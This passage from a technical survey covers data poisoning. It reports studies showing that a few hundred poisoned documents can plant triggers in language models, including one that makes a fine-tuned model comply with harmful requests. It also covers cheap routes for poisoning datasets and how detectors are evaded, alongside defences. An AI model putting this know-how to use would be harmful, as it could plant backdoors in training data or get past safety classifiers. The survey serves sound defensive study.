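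Khan and Abusaqer also tested a backdoor. They put a small white square in the corner of some training images and changed those images' labels to the target class. With 5% of the training images altered, the attack succeeded between 96.7% and 100% of the time on all three classifiers and both datasets. Raising the share to 20% made almost no difference because the success rate was already close to 100%. The 5% share was 400 images, and the experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough.

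### A constant number of documents

The best evidence on how the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs changes with the amount of clean data comes from language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

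Earlier work assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. At 0.1%, for example, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens to the 13-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues instead inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, whatever the size of the training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

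The backdoor was a denial-of-service attack, in which the model writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training. They compared the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. A perplexity increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

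The increase exceeded 200 at the end of training for every model size with either 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after they had seen about the same number of poisoned documents. This was clearest with 500 documents.

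Souly and colleagues checked the result with another behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

The concentration of poisoned examples in each batch also mattered. Training processes examples in batches and updates the weights once per batch. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. In one test, planting the backdoor reliably took four updates on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, or about 4,100 examples at 1,024 per batch. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned data, which would explain why packing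 more into each batch raises the total.

### Fine-tuning

The same pattern appeared when the attacker poisoned only the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests only if they contained a trigger. Across datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The model still refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger.

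They also fitted a curve to these results. For a dataset of *n* examples with β poisoned ones, the success rate was approximately

0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^β).

On this curve, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000. If the number needed grew in proportion to *n*, the second figure would be 3,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so the curve summarizes the tested range but is a poor basis for predictions far beyond it.

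OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results. The attack that switched its answers to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed depended much more on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number from 20 to 90.

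The attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the dataset. When they all came first, later training on clean data mostly removed the backdoor, and after 100,000 clean examples the success rate was close to zero.

### How far this carries over to classifiers

The figure of 250 documents doesn't transfer to a classifier, because a poisoned image or email gives a classifier only one wrong label to learn from. Each poisoned document in the denial-of-service attack contained between 400 and 900 random tokens, so the 250 documents gave the model well over 100,000 random tokens to learn from. However, a classifier only has to learn to output one of a few labels, which may be easier than learning to write gibberish.

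In the main experiments, the models grew along with the data. Larger language models learn more from each example, which may have offset some of the dilution. The fine-tuning results are more relevant to someone who retrains the same classifier on ever more data, because the model stayed the same while the dataset grew a hundredfold.

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and didn't show that a backdoor planted in the original training data survives the safety training that commercial models later go through. In a simplified test, further training on examples of the correct behaviour reduced the success of the German backdoor in Pythia to nearly zero. Still, a post from April 2026 reports that a near-constant number of poisoned examples was also enough to compromise a safety classifier, a model that screens text for harmful content.

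### Why a trigger can escape dilution

The two sets of results are consistent if the damage depends on how much of the clean data contradicts the poisoned examples, though this is an inference that none of the experiments tested directly. Each new batch of clean data adds ordinary inputs with the right label, which work against an indiscriminate attack. But clean data rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so adding more does almost nothing to counter the backdoor.

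In the dictionary attack on the spam filter, the number of insertions needed to turn a word into evidence of spam grows with the dataset for some words but not for others. A word found in 100 of 1,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 1,000 spam messages took 106 insertions, and would take 1,056 with ten times as much mail of the same kind. A word that never appears in legitimate mail takes one insertion, however much clean mail there is. Attacks on a subpopulation also need more insertions as the dataset grows, because the attacker has to outweigh more correct examples from the group.

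The formula for mislabelled copies also predicts how large the training set must be before a constant number of insertions stops being enough. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in one clean example in 10 million, always with another label, and the attacker inserts 250 examples. With 1 million clean examples, almost every training example that contains the trigger has the attacker's label. With 1 billion, about 100 clean examples contain the trigger, and 71% of all examples with the trigger have the attacker's label. With 10 billion, that share falls to 20%, and a classifier that learned the true proportions would no longer give the attacker's label to inputs that contain the trigger.

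A lack of contradiction is only part of the explanation, because 100 documents failed even though clean data presumably contradicted them no more than it contradicted 250. The model also needs a certain number of updates to learn the pattern, which fits the finding that a lower learning rate requires more poisoned examples. In a single pass through the data with a fixed batch size, how much a poisoned example changes the weights doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

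With other ways of training, the poisoned share of the training set could matter again. Suppose a linear classifier minimises its average loss plus a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of its squared weights. With *m* poisoned examples among *N* clean ones, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the trigger's weight is at most about *m*/*N* in size, so the weight can't grow beyond about *m*/(λ*N*). The earlier example needed a trigger weight of 3. With λ = 0.0001, that takes about 3 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones and about 300 among 1 million. The number needed then grows with the amount of clean data, even though no clean example contains the trigger.

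In the fine-tuning experiments, the attacker might have needed more poisoned examples if the extra clean data had been refusals of harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test this. They enlarged the datasets with harmless questions and answers, which don't show a model how to respond to a harmful request, and always kept the number of correctly refused harmful requests equal to the number of poisoned ones. In tests with poisoned examples at the start of training, clean data also weakened the backdoor somewhat, even though it did not contain the trigger.

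### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

All the results so far concern particular attacks on particular training methods. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) ask how much poisoning the best possible defence could tolerate. For a given input, let *n* be the smallest number of clean examples from which any reasonable learner can classify it correctly with some fixed probability. They conjecture that no defence trained on *N* examples can classify that input reliably if the number of poisoned examples exceeds a constant times *N*/*n*, where the constant doesn't depend on *N* or *n*.

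The intuition is that *n* examples drawn at random from the training set are just enough to learn the answer. If the attacker controls *N*/*n* of the *N* examples, such a draw contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner can't rely on all *n* being clean.

Suppose a perfect feature extractor has already sorted all inputs into *k* = 10 equally common clusters, one for each class, so the learner only has to match labels to clusters. On average, it needs ten examples to get the first one from a given cluster. It can sometimes work out a label by elimination, but Wang and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed still grows at least in proportion to *k*.

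Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, with 1,000 in each cluster. An attacker wants to hide that cluster 1 has label A, and chooses to confuse it with cluster 2, which has label B. The attacker inserts 1,000 examples from cluster 1 labelled B and 1,000 from cluster 2 labelled A. Each of the two clusters now has 1,000 examples with each label. Swapping A and B throughout would leave the dataset unchanged, so a learner that relies only on the data can do no better than guess which of the two labels belongs to which cluster.

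| Classes | Clean examples needed, roughly | *N*/*n* | Insertions that force a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |

The number of insertions is always twice *N*/*n*. If the training set grows to 1 million examples, every number in the last two columns becomes 100 times larger, so for a fixed task the best possible defence can withstand insertions equal to a constant share of the training set.

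The conjecture assumes a stronger attacker, who knows the true distribution of the data and can remove examples as well as insert them. This attacker aims to reduce accuracy on the chosen input to that of a random guess among all the classes. In the ten-class case, they could swap the labels A and B on all 2,000 examples, which counts as 2,000 removals and 2,000 insertions. The data would then be exactly what an honest source with the opposite labels would produce. A defence might tolerate somewhat more from an attacker who can only insert examples.

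Wang and colleagues also prove the relationship for classes that follow normal distributions with equal spread in every direction. If an input lies nearly halfway between two class centres, a learner needs many clean examples to classify it correctly, and a few poisoned ones can change the result. Inputs close to their own class centre are easier to learn and harder to attack. A more general theorem shows why the two quantities are linked. If two possible sources of data differ by a small amount δ, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can disguise one as the other by changing a share δ of the training set. The full conjecture remains unproven, and nobody knows *n* exactly for a large neural network.

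The conjecture limits how much poisoning the best defence can tolerate, but ordinary training may tolerate less, so attacks that succeed with a constant number of poisoned documents are consistent with it. For a fixed task, *N*/*n* grows with the training set, so 250 insertions eventually fall far below the limit. An earlier analysis by Gao and colleagues (2021), which Wang and colleagues cite, similarly implies that a defence is possible if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set. If the conjecture is right, methods that train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote come within a constant factor of the best possible tolerance, provided each model learns from as few examples as possible.

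## Limiting who can add training examples, and how many

The number of examples an attacker can insert depends on how outsiders' data reach the training set. Some classifiers learn from user reports, others from files on sharing platforms or from pictures and text on the web. The defender can often limit this number when collecting the data.

### User reports and shared files

Webmail services let users mark a message as spam or legitimate, and spam filters can train on these reports. A spammer with an account controls both the message and its label, because they can send spam to that account and report it as legitimate. The number of training examples they can add is the number of accounts they have multiplied by the number of reports the service accepts from each. For the dictionary attack, Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages.

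Spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", according to Bursztein (2018) in *Attacks against machine learning*. This is Google's account, and it doesn't say whether any of the attempts changed what the filter let through. NIST dates the attacks on Gmail to around 2016 and describes attackers sending millions of emails to poison the filter, so the two accounts may refer to different campaigns.

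*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes spammers who used bots to control large collections of compromised webmail accounts. The bots voted "not spam" on incoming spam, which let the computers that sent it keep sending for longer.

On malware-sharing platforms, outsiders usually supply the files but not the labels. NIST cites a report by the research organisation MITRE of an incident on VirusTotal, which accepts suspicious files from the public. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which led to that family being misclassified. An attacker using this route can add as many files as the platform will accept.

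### Expired domains in image datasets

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label. The maintainers avoid distributing the pictures because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so users have to download them from the original sites. If a site's domain name has expired, an attacker can buy it and put any picture at the listed addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different pictures.

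This has the same effect as inserting examples, because the original pictures disappeared when the domain expired. The attacker can't edit the captions, but can choose domains with useful captions and pair those captions with unrelated pictures.

Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two locations, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. At July 2023 prices, buying enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost less than $60 a year. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in six of the datasets. The third column gives minimum percentages, and the last column converts them into numbers of images.

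| Dataset | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| CC-3M (2018) | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

Older datasets generally have more expired domains, so the same money buys a larger share of their images. But these datasets are much smaller, so that share amounts to far fewer images. All of these shares are far below the 3% used in many of the indiscriminate attacks described earlier. An attack that needs only a few hundred images, regardless of dataset size, would be affordable on most of the datasets.

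New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on its release day $1,000 would already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, which gave some domains time to expire.

The attack only affects people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the expired domains. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but they returned an error message each time instead of a picture.

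"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten classes, such as "apple", the researchers picked 1,000 captions that contained the word and belonged to images on domains that were for sale, then replaced all those images with a single unrelated picture. They also put ten harmless pictures under captions marked as unsafe. They then trained one CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with captions and can also classify pictures. It misclassified six of the first ten pictures, and a safety filter built on CLIP features would have flagged nine of the harmless ones. Each picture had replaced only 0.00025% of the dataset. The test covered few pictures and only one training run, but it shows that an attacker can succeed without writing the captions.

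Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used this attack. They searched for domains that had changed both owner and pictures since the dataset's release. Among CC-3M domains with more than ten listed images, they found only one, which belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they checked a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious.

### Edits timed before a snapshot

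Text datasets often draw on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but datasets use periodic copies of the site, called snapshots, and a bad edit stays in a snapshot even after someone removes it from the site. When Carlini and colleagues studied the snapshots in 2022, the copying software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict when it would reach most articles to within about half an hour.

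They found that about 32% of reversions in 18 months of past edits came more than an hour after the edit. Combining the two measurements, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot. The figure ranged from about 1% to 25% for the other language editions they examined. Most of these were easier to poison than the English one, largely because smaller sites take less time to copy and the timing is easier to predict.

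The researchers calculated these figures from public records and made no edits. The 6.5% is best read as the chance that one edit survives long enough. Poisoning 6.5% of the whole encyclopedia would require an edit to every article, which bans and limits on editing would prevent. But an attacker interested in a few articles could try each of them several times and do better than 6.5%.

### What hashes and changes of timing cost

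A dataset's maintainer can block split-view poisoning by publishing each picture's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The downloading program recomputes the hash and discards any picture whose hash doesn't match the published one. This doesn't help if the picture was already poisoned when the maintainer computed the hash.

A strict check also rejects images that websites have only resized or recompressed, as they often do. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The check would have discarded 62% of the available images, almost all presumably harmless, to keep out the roughly 0.08% that an attacker could have bought for $1,000. A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when an image is resized, would keep more of them, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until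 its perceptual hash matches the original's.

For snapshots, Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in random order or delaying publication. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the site spreads the copying randomly over 24 hours, an edit that lasts 2.5 hours has only about a 10% chance of being copied. This would add little time, because copying the English edition already takes nearly a day. The site could instead hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Compared with a five-minute window, this would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%, but the data would be slightly older and the people who prepare the snapshot would have more work. Both methods are weaker if the attacker keeps repeating the edit from new accounts or makes an edit that looks correct to readers.

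By the 2024 version of the paper, six datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, had published hashes of their images. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. But three more datasets had come out without hashes since the paper first appeared. Hashes also help only if people who download the images check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

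Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem, but the paper doesn't report a change in how Wikimedia makes snapshots. Government guidance from May 2025 still describes the snapshots as happening at known times, but that description relies on the same paper.

The paper's reviewers objected that the split-view attack works only on datasets without standard integrity checks, so it reveals no new flaw in those checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that nearly every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them. Both are right, but the low rate of checking is more useful for a defender to know, because it means the protection exists but people find it too costly or inconvenient to use.

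### Caps on each contributor

Hashes don't apply to user reports, which are new by definition. Bursztein recommends preventing a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying much of the training data. The defender can cap the number of examples from each user, or give each further report from the same user less weight.

Suppose 100,000 honest users each report two emails, giving 200,000 clean examples. The table shows how many accounts an attacker needs for a budget of 3%, or 6,000 examples, and for an attack that takes 250 examples regardless of dataset size. In the last row, an account's second report counts half as much as its first, its third counts a third as much, and so on, up to ten reports. The same rule applies to honest users, and both targets are measured in total weight.

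| Rule | Accounts for a 3% budget | Accounts for 250 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1 | 1 |
| Ten reports per account | 600 | 25 |
| Two reports per account | 3,000 | 125 |
| Decreasing weight, up to ten reports | 1,537 | 86 |

With ten times as many honest users, the values in the middle column would be ten times larger from the second row down, but the last column wouldn't change. Caps are therefore a much better defence against attacks that need a share of the data than against attacks that need a constant number of examples.

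The cap works only as well as the defender can tell people apart. Bursztein points out that limits on each account and address lead attackers to buy more of both on black markets. Compromised accounts, like those that Ramachandran and colleagues describe, are harder to exclude than new ones because they belong to real people and may have years of normal activity. Caps also don't stop a large group of people acting together, such as the 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking in app stores.

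The defender can instead make each contribution require more work. Virus Bulletin (2006) describes SpamOrHam, a site where volunteers labelled emails. They had to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs, before each batch of up to ten emails. Submitting 6,000 false labels would therefore take at least 600 puzzles, which is a nuisance for an attacker working alone but less of one for an attacker who can pay others to solve them.

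### Delays and trusted labels

NIST notes that the attackers of Gmail and VirusTotal relied on the systems being continually retrained on new data. A defender who waits before training on new examples has time to notice a sudden wave of reports or to close fake accounts. However, the filter also takes longer to learn about new kinds of genuine spam.

A delay also gives the defender time to test the new classifier. Bursztein suggests comparing its results with the old classifier's on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of trusted examples. These tests should reveal a large shift in the decision boundary, but probably not a backdoor or a targeted attack.

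Another option is to accept examples from outsiders but not their labels. Securelist, the research blog of the security company Kaspersky, describes a spam model that trains on collected message headers and takes its labels from the company's own anti-spam engine. An outsider can't poison this model just by reporting spam as legitimate. They would have to send messages that the engine mislabels, or correctly labelled messages that still do damage, as in the dictionary attack.

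Human checkers have the same weakness. In a study cited by Han and colleagues, 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned examples that had altered features but correct labels. If an attacker needs 50 such images to remain in the training set and the annotators remove 14%, inserting about 58 is enough. Inspection at that level adds little to the attacker's work, while the defender's work grows with every example checked. It is still worthwhile for catching plainly wrong labels.

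### Provenance records

In May 2025, six security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on protecting AI data (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). The guidance treats poisoning through expired domains and timed edits as a realistic threat and adopts the countermeasures that Carlini and colleagues proposed. It also recommends keeping a provenance record, a log of where each example came from and what has happened to it since.

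The log should be append-only, so nobody can erase or rewrite earlier entries. The organisation digitally signs the original data when they arrive, and anyone who later changes an example signs the new version. Even a resized picture becomes a separate entry. Before each training run, the organisation checks the database's certificate, and if the check fails, it cancels the run and audits the data.

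Signed provenance records make it hard to tamper with data after collection, but a poisoned example that arrives through the normal route also gets a valid signature. NIST therefore suggests protecting datasets this way after the defender has removed suspicious examples. Provenance records are more useful once an attack has been discovered, because a defender who has traced one poisoned example to an account or domain can remove everything else from that source and retrain. An attacker can make this harder by spreading the examples over many accounts.

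Data crawled from the open web are the hardest to protect, because there is no original version to hash and no trusted editor to correct mistakes. The agencies suggest using a picture and caption only if the same pair appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This would also exclude most rare material. The agencies advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use them for now.

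They also recommend adding more clean data, including slightly altered copies of existing examples, to outnumber the poisoned ones. This would probably do little against a backdoor that needs the same number of poisoned examples however large the training set is. If the defender makes altered copies of the whole training set, the poisoned examples are copied too, and their share stays the same.

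## Detecting and removing poisoned examples

Limits on contributors reduce the number of poisoned examples in a training set but rarely eliminate them. Data sanitisation is the attempt to find and remove the rest before training.

### A score, a threshold and retraining

The defender scores every example for how unusual it is, removes those that score above a threshold, and trains the classifier on the rest. Koh and colleagues tested five scores. Each is calculated from the clean and poisoned data together, because the defender doesn't yet know which is which. Below, μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the two classes in the combined data, and μ_y is the mean of all examples with the same label as *x*.

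- The distance to the class centre is ‖*x* − μ_y‖.
- The distance along the line between the centres is |(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ(*x* − μ_y)|. It ignores every direction except the one from one class centre to the other.
- The training loss is the example's loss under a classifier trained on all the data, before any removal.
- The distance from a low-dimensional subspace measures how badly a few main directions describe the example. The defender picks the smallest set of directions that reproduces the whole dataset with an error below 5%.
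- The distance to the nearest neighbours is the distance from the example to its fifth-closest neighbour.

Koh and colleagues set the threshold for each class so that the defender removes 5% of that class's examples, whether or not there has been an attack.

The scores can disagree completely. Suppose the class centres are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the clean data vary mainly in the first feature, and the classifier uses the hinge loss with weights (1, 0). The table gives four of the scores for two inserted examples, both labelled as the lower class.

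| Score | Example at (3, 0) | Example at (−1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | 4 | 4 |
| Distance along the line between centres | 8 | 0 |
| Training loss | 4 | 0 |
| Distance from main direction | 0 | 4 |

The example at (3, 0) is more dangerous, because it lies well inside the upper class, and the subspace score does not detect it. The nearest-neighbour score depends on which other examples are nearby, so a lone example at either position scores high, but ten copies at the same position all score zero.

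Filtering out examples that are far from their class centre protects less as the number of features grows. In a class with 5,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean example is about √5,000, or 71, from the centre, because small deviations in thousands of features add up. In any single direction, though, clean examples are rarely more than 3 from the centre. An attacker can therefore place an example 70 standard deviations out in the most harmful direction without making its overall distance unusual. Scoring examples by their position along the line between the class centres blocks this only in the direction of that line.

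Koh and colleagues doubt that even generative models of the clean data could screen out poisoned examples, because for many distributions a perfect model would still let an attacker skew the data's statistics. For example, if the 5,000 features are normally distributed, the probability density depends only on the distance from the centre, so the example placed 70 units out in one direction is as likely as a typical clean one.

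### Measuring each example's effect

In their trial, Nelson and colleagues caught the dictionary messages with a test called Reject on Negative Impact. The defender trains one classifier on a small trusted set and another on the same set plus one candidate example. The defender rejects the candidate if adding it makes the classifier much worse.

The one-feature classifier from the first section shows why the trusted set has to be small. When each class has ten trusted points, with averages of −1 and +1, adding one point at +10 with the lower class's label moves the boundary from 0 to 0.5. The average error rises from 15.9% to 18.8%, which is easy to measure. With 100 trusted points in each class, the same point raises the error by only about 0.04 percentage points.

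The method requires training a classifier for every candidate example, which is impractical for large neural networks. It can also miss examples that do harm only in combination, and attacks whose harm doesn't show up in the test, such as the focused attack on a single future email. It would probably also miss a backdoor, unless the defender happened to test inputs containing the trigger.

Trusted examples can also improve the other scores. Paudice and colleagues (2018) measured each example's distance only to trusted neighbours, so an attacker gains nothing by inserting many copies close together. However, trusted data are expensive, and a defender with plenty could train on those alone. The trusted examples also have to be very clean. Han and colleagues cite tests of five defences whose performance collapsed even when less than 1% of the trusted examples they relied on were poisoned.

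### Attacks designed to pass the filters

The five filters stopped every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried. On the Enron spam data, for instance, the original min-max attack raised test error to only 10% against the loss filter, even after they improved how it rounded word counts. The filter removed many of the poisoned emails because they had a high loss.

Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to get past the filters. At ε = 3%, the attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews (the increases given in the first section), against whichever of the five filters protected the classifier best. On Enron, the defender removed about 213 of the 4,261 emails, although only 124 of the 4,261 were poisoned, so a lenient threshold doesn't explain the attacks' success.

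Attackers can cluster poisoned examples to get them past the nearest-neighbour and subspace filters, and by the two-point theorem this doesn't reduce the damage. Both filters adapt so closely to the data that a few dozen coordinated examples can change which examples count as normal.

An attacker can't move a class centre far with 3% of the data. To get past the two filters based on class centres, the attacker instead uses constrained placement, which means looking for the most harmful example within each filter's threshold.

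Clustering the poisoned examples helps them evade the loss filter, because clustered examples tend to end up with a low loss. In the KKT and min-max attacks, the attacker also requires each poisoned example to have a low loss under the target parameters, so the examples pass the filter if training ends near those parameters. Adding this requirement allowed the min-max attack to evade the filter.

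The attacker in these tests knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. The attacker did not know which of the five filters the defender would use, so tried to evade them all. The experiments applied each filter separately. A defender could apply all five at once, but would lose more clean data, and attacks designed to pass every filter might still get through.

The loss filter can still catch the poisoned examples if the attacker guesses wrong about the defender's model. A defender can make the model harder to guess by varying the training procedure, but a cautious attacker can respond by aiming for a lower loss than the filter requires.

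These results are for a small budget, at which the poisoned data barely move the class centres. On Enron, updating the filter limits to account for the inserted points raised the error by only a few percentage points. Doing so mattered much more at ε = 30%. On the digits 1 and 7, the influence attack added 1.1 points of error when the attacker ignored the inserted points' effect on the filter and 7.5 when they used it. At the same budget, Steinhardt and colleagues had added 39 points with an attack that moved the centres enough to disable the filter along the line between them. A defender who can calculate the centres from trusted data avoids this problem.

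### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

A trigger that covers a few pixels hardly changes an image's distance from other images. It may change the features in a neural network's last layer much more, because the network has learned to use the trigger. Two methods from 2018 use these features to look for poisoned examples.

Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced, work as follows:

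1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. For each class, collect the network's features for every example with that label and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the mean in that direction, remove those with the highest scores, and train again.

Removing the examples that lie farthest from the class mean along the main direction of variation works if the poisoned examples are far enough from the clean ones to create that direction. When a share η of a class is poisoned and its mean features are a distance *d* from those of the clean examples, the difference adds η(1 − η)*d*² to the variance along the line between the two means. Suppose the natural variance along that line is 1, and the largest natural variance in any other direction is 4. The poisoned examples then have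 to add more than 3 for their direction to become the main one. This requires *d* to be above 5.8 if they make up 10% of the class, and above 17.4 if they make up 1%. With a smaller gap, the method removes clean examples that are unusual in some other way.

Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced, divides the last-layer features of each class into two groups and treats the smaller group as poisoned. This can fail if a class naturally contains two kinds of image, since the smaller group may then be clean. It is also unreliable when half the examples in a class are poisoned, as in the latent-class experiments described earlier.

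Unequal class sizes weaken both methods. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who take images from small classes, add a trigger and label them as the largest class, so that the poisoned images are a small share of that class. On handwritten digits, activation clustering found 62% of the poisoned images when the largest class was twice the size of the others, 32% when it was 100 times the size, and 0.1% when it was 200 times the size. The attack also became more effective as the imbalance grew, even with the same number of poisoned images.

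An attacker can also try to keep the features of poisoned and clean images from separating. Spectral signatures found 12% and 16% of the poisoned images from two attacks designed to do this in a mildly imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, and activation clustering found 21% for both attacks.

### Stability under random noise

Lin and colleagues developed Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP), a detector that scores each image without comparing it to others in its class. It relies on the observation that adding random noise changes a network's predictions less for triggered images, which often keep the attacker's label, than for clean images.

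The defender trains a preliminary network on the suspicious data, long enough for it to learn any backdoor. They then make three noisy copies of each image and, for each copy, record the largest change in any of the network's class probabilities. The image's score is the average of these three changes, and a low score is suspicious. For example, a poisoned image with changes of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03 scores 0.02, while a clean image with changes of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.70 scores about 0.52.

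To set the threshold, the defender scores 100 trusted clean images and takes the sixth-lowest score. If the inspected clean images come from the same distribution as the trusted ones, the average chance of flagging one is at most 0.05 + 1/101, or about 6%. The threshold varies with the network. It was about 0.5 for balanced data and 0.001 for a size ratio of 200.

The measured false-alarm rates were often far above 6%. They ranged from 1.2% to 31.2% across four image datasets with different degrees of imbalance. One likely reason is that the network was trained on the images under inspection but not on the trusted ones. It may therefore be more confident about the inspected images, which would make its predictions for them more stable and their scores lower.

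Lin and colleagues also offer a certificate, a condition under which they say detection is guaranteed. For noise with standard deviation σ, the trigger δ must satisfy

‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(*p* − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(*p̄*)).

Here *p* is the probability that the network gives the triggered image the attacker's label, and *p̄* is an upper limit on how often it gives that label to noisy copies without the trigger. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and ζ is an upper limit on the triggered image's own RPP score. With σ = 1, *p* = 0.99, *p̄* = 0.3 and ζ = 0.5, the trigger's length must be at least 0.5.

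This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The defender can't measure ζ, so Lin and colleagues use the detection threshold in its place. But any image scoring at or below the threshold is detected by definition, so the certificate appears to be circular. The measured detection rates are better evidence of the method's value. The next table gives some of these rates for CIFAR-10. The first number in each cell is the share of poisoned images detected, and the second is the share of clean images flagged by mistake.

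| Attack | Largest class ÷ smallest | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 2 | 56% / 1% | 56% / 16% | 97% / 3% |
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 100 | 30% / 5% | 39% / 0.4% | 100% / 9% |
| Blended image (Blend) | 2 | 58% / 10% | 43% / 14% | 90% / 9% |
| Blended image (Blend) | 100 | 30% / 7% | 21% / 3% | 80% / 16% |
| Blended, made hard to separate | 2 | 16% / 4% | 21% / 13% | 87% / 11% |
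| Blended, made hard to separate | 100 | 20% / 5% | 11% / 5% | 69% / 15% |
| Computed noise (Narcissus) | 2 | 8% / 8% | 4% / 22% | 96% / 17% |
| Computed noise (Narcissus) | 100 | 0% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 67% / 19% |

RPP detected many more poisoned images than the older methods, but its performance also fell with severe imbalance. At an imbalance ratio of 100, it found between 52% and 100% of the poisoned images, depending on the attack. The attacks in this comparison all had success rates above 90%, and a weaker backdoor might leave less stable predictions.

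Lin and colleagues tested RPP against two adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In one, the attacker used a fainter trigger and poisoned 10% of the data to keep the attack effective. RPP detected 99.7% of the poisoned images when the classes were balanced but 46.5% at an imbalance ratio of 200. In the other, the attacker kept the correct labels on a fifth of the poisoned images and added noise to them, so that the trigger predicted the attacker's label less reliably. Detection fell from 90% with balanced classes to 60% at a ratio of 200. The researchers make no claim about stronger attacks, such as poisoning the trusted images or optimising examples directly against the score.

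### Comparing with known poisoned examples

A defender investigating an attack may already have found a few poisoned examples. SAGE, a method by Han and colleagues, compares each training image with a small verified set that includes such examples. Their standard set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.
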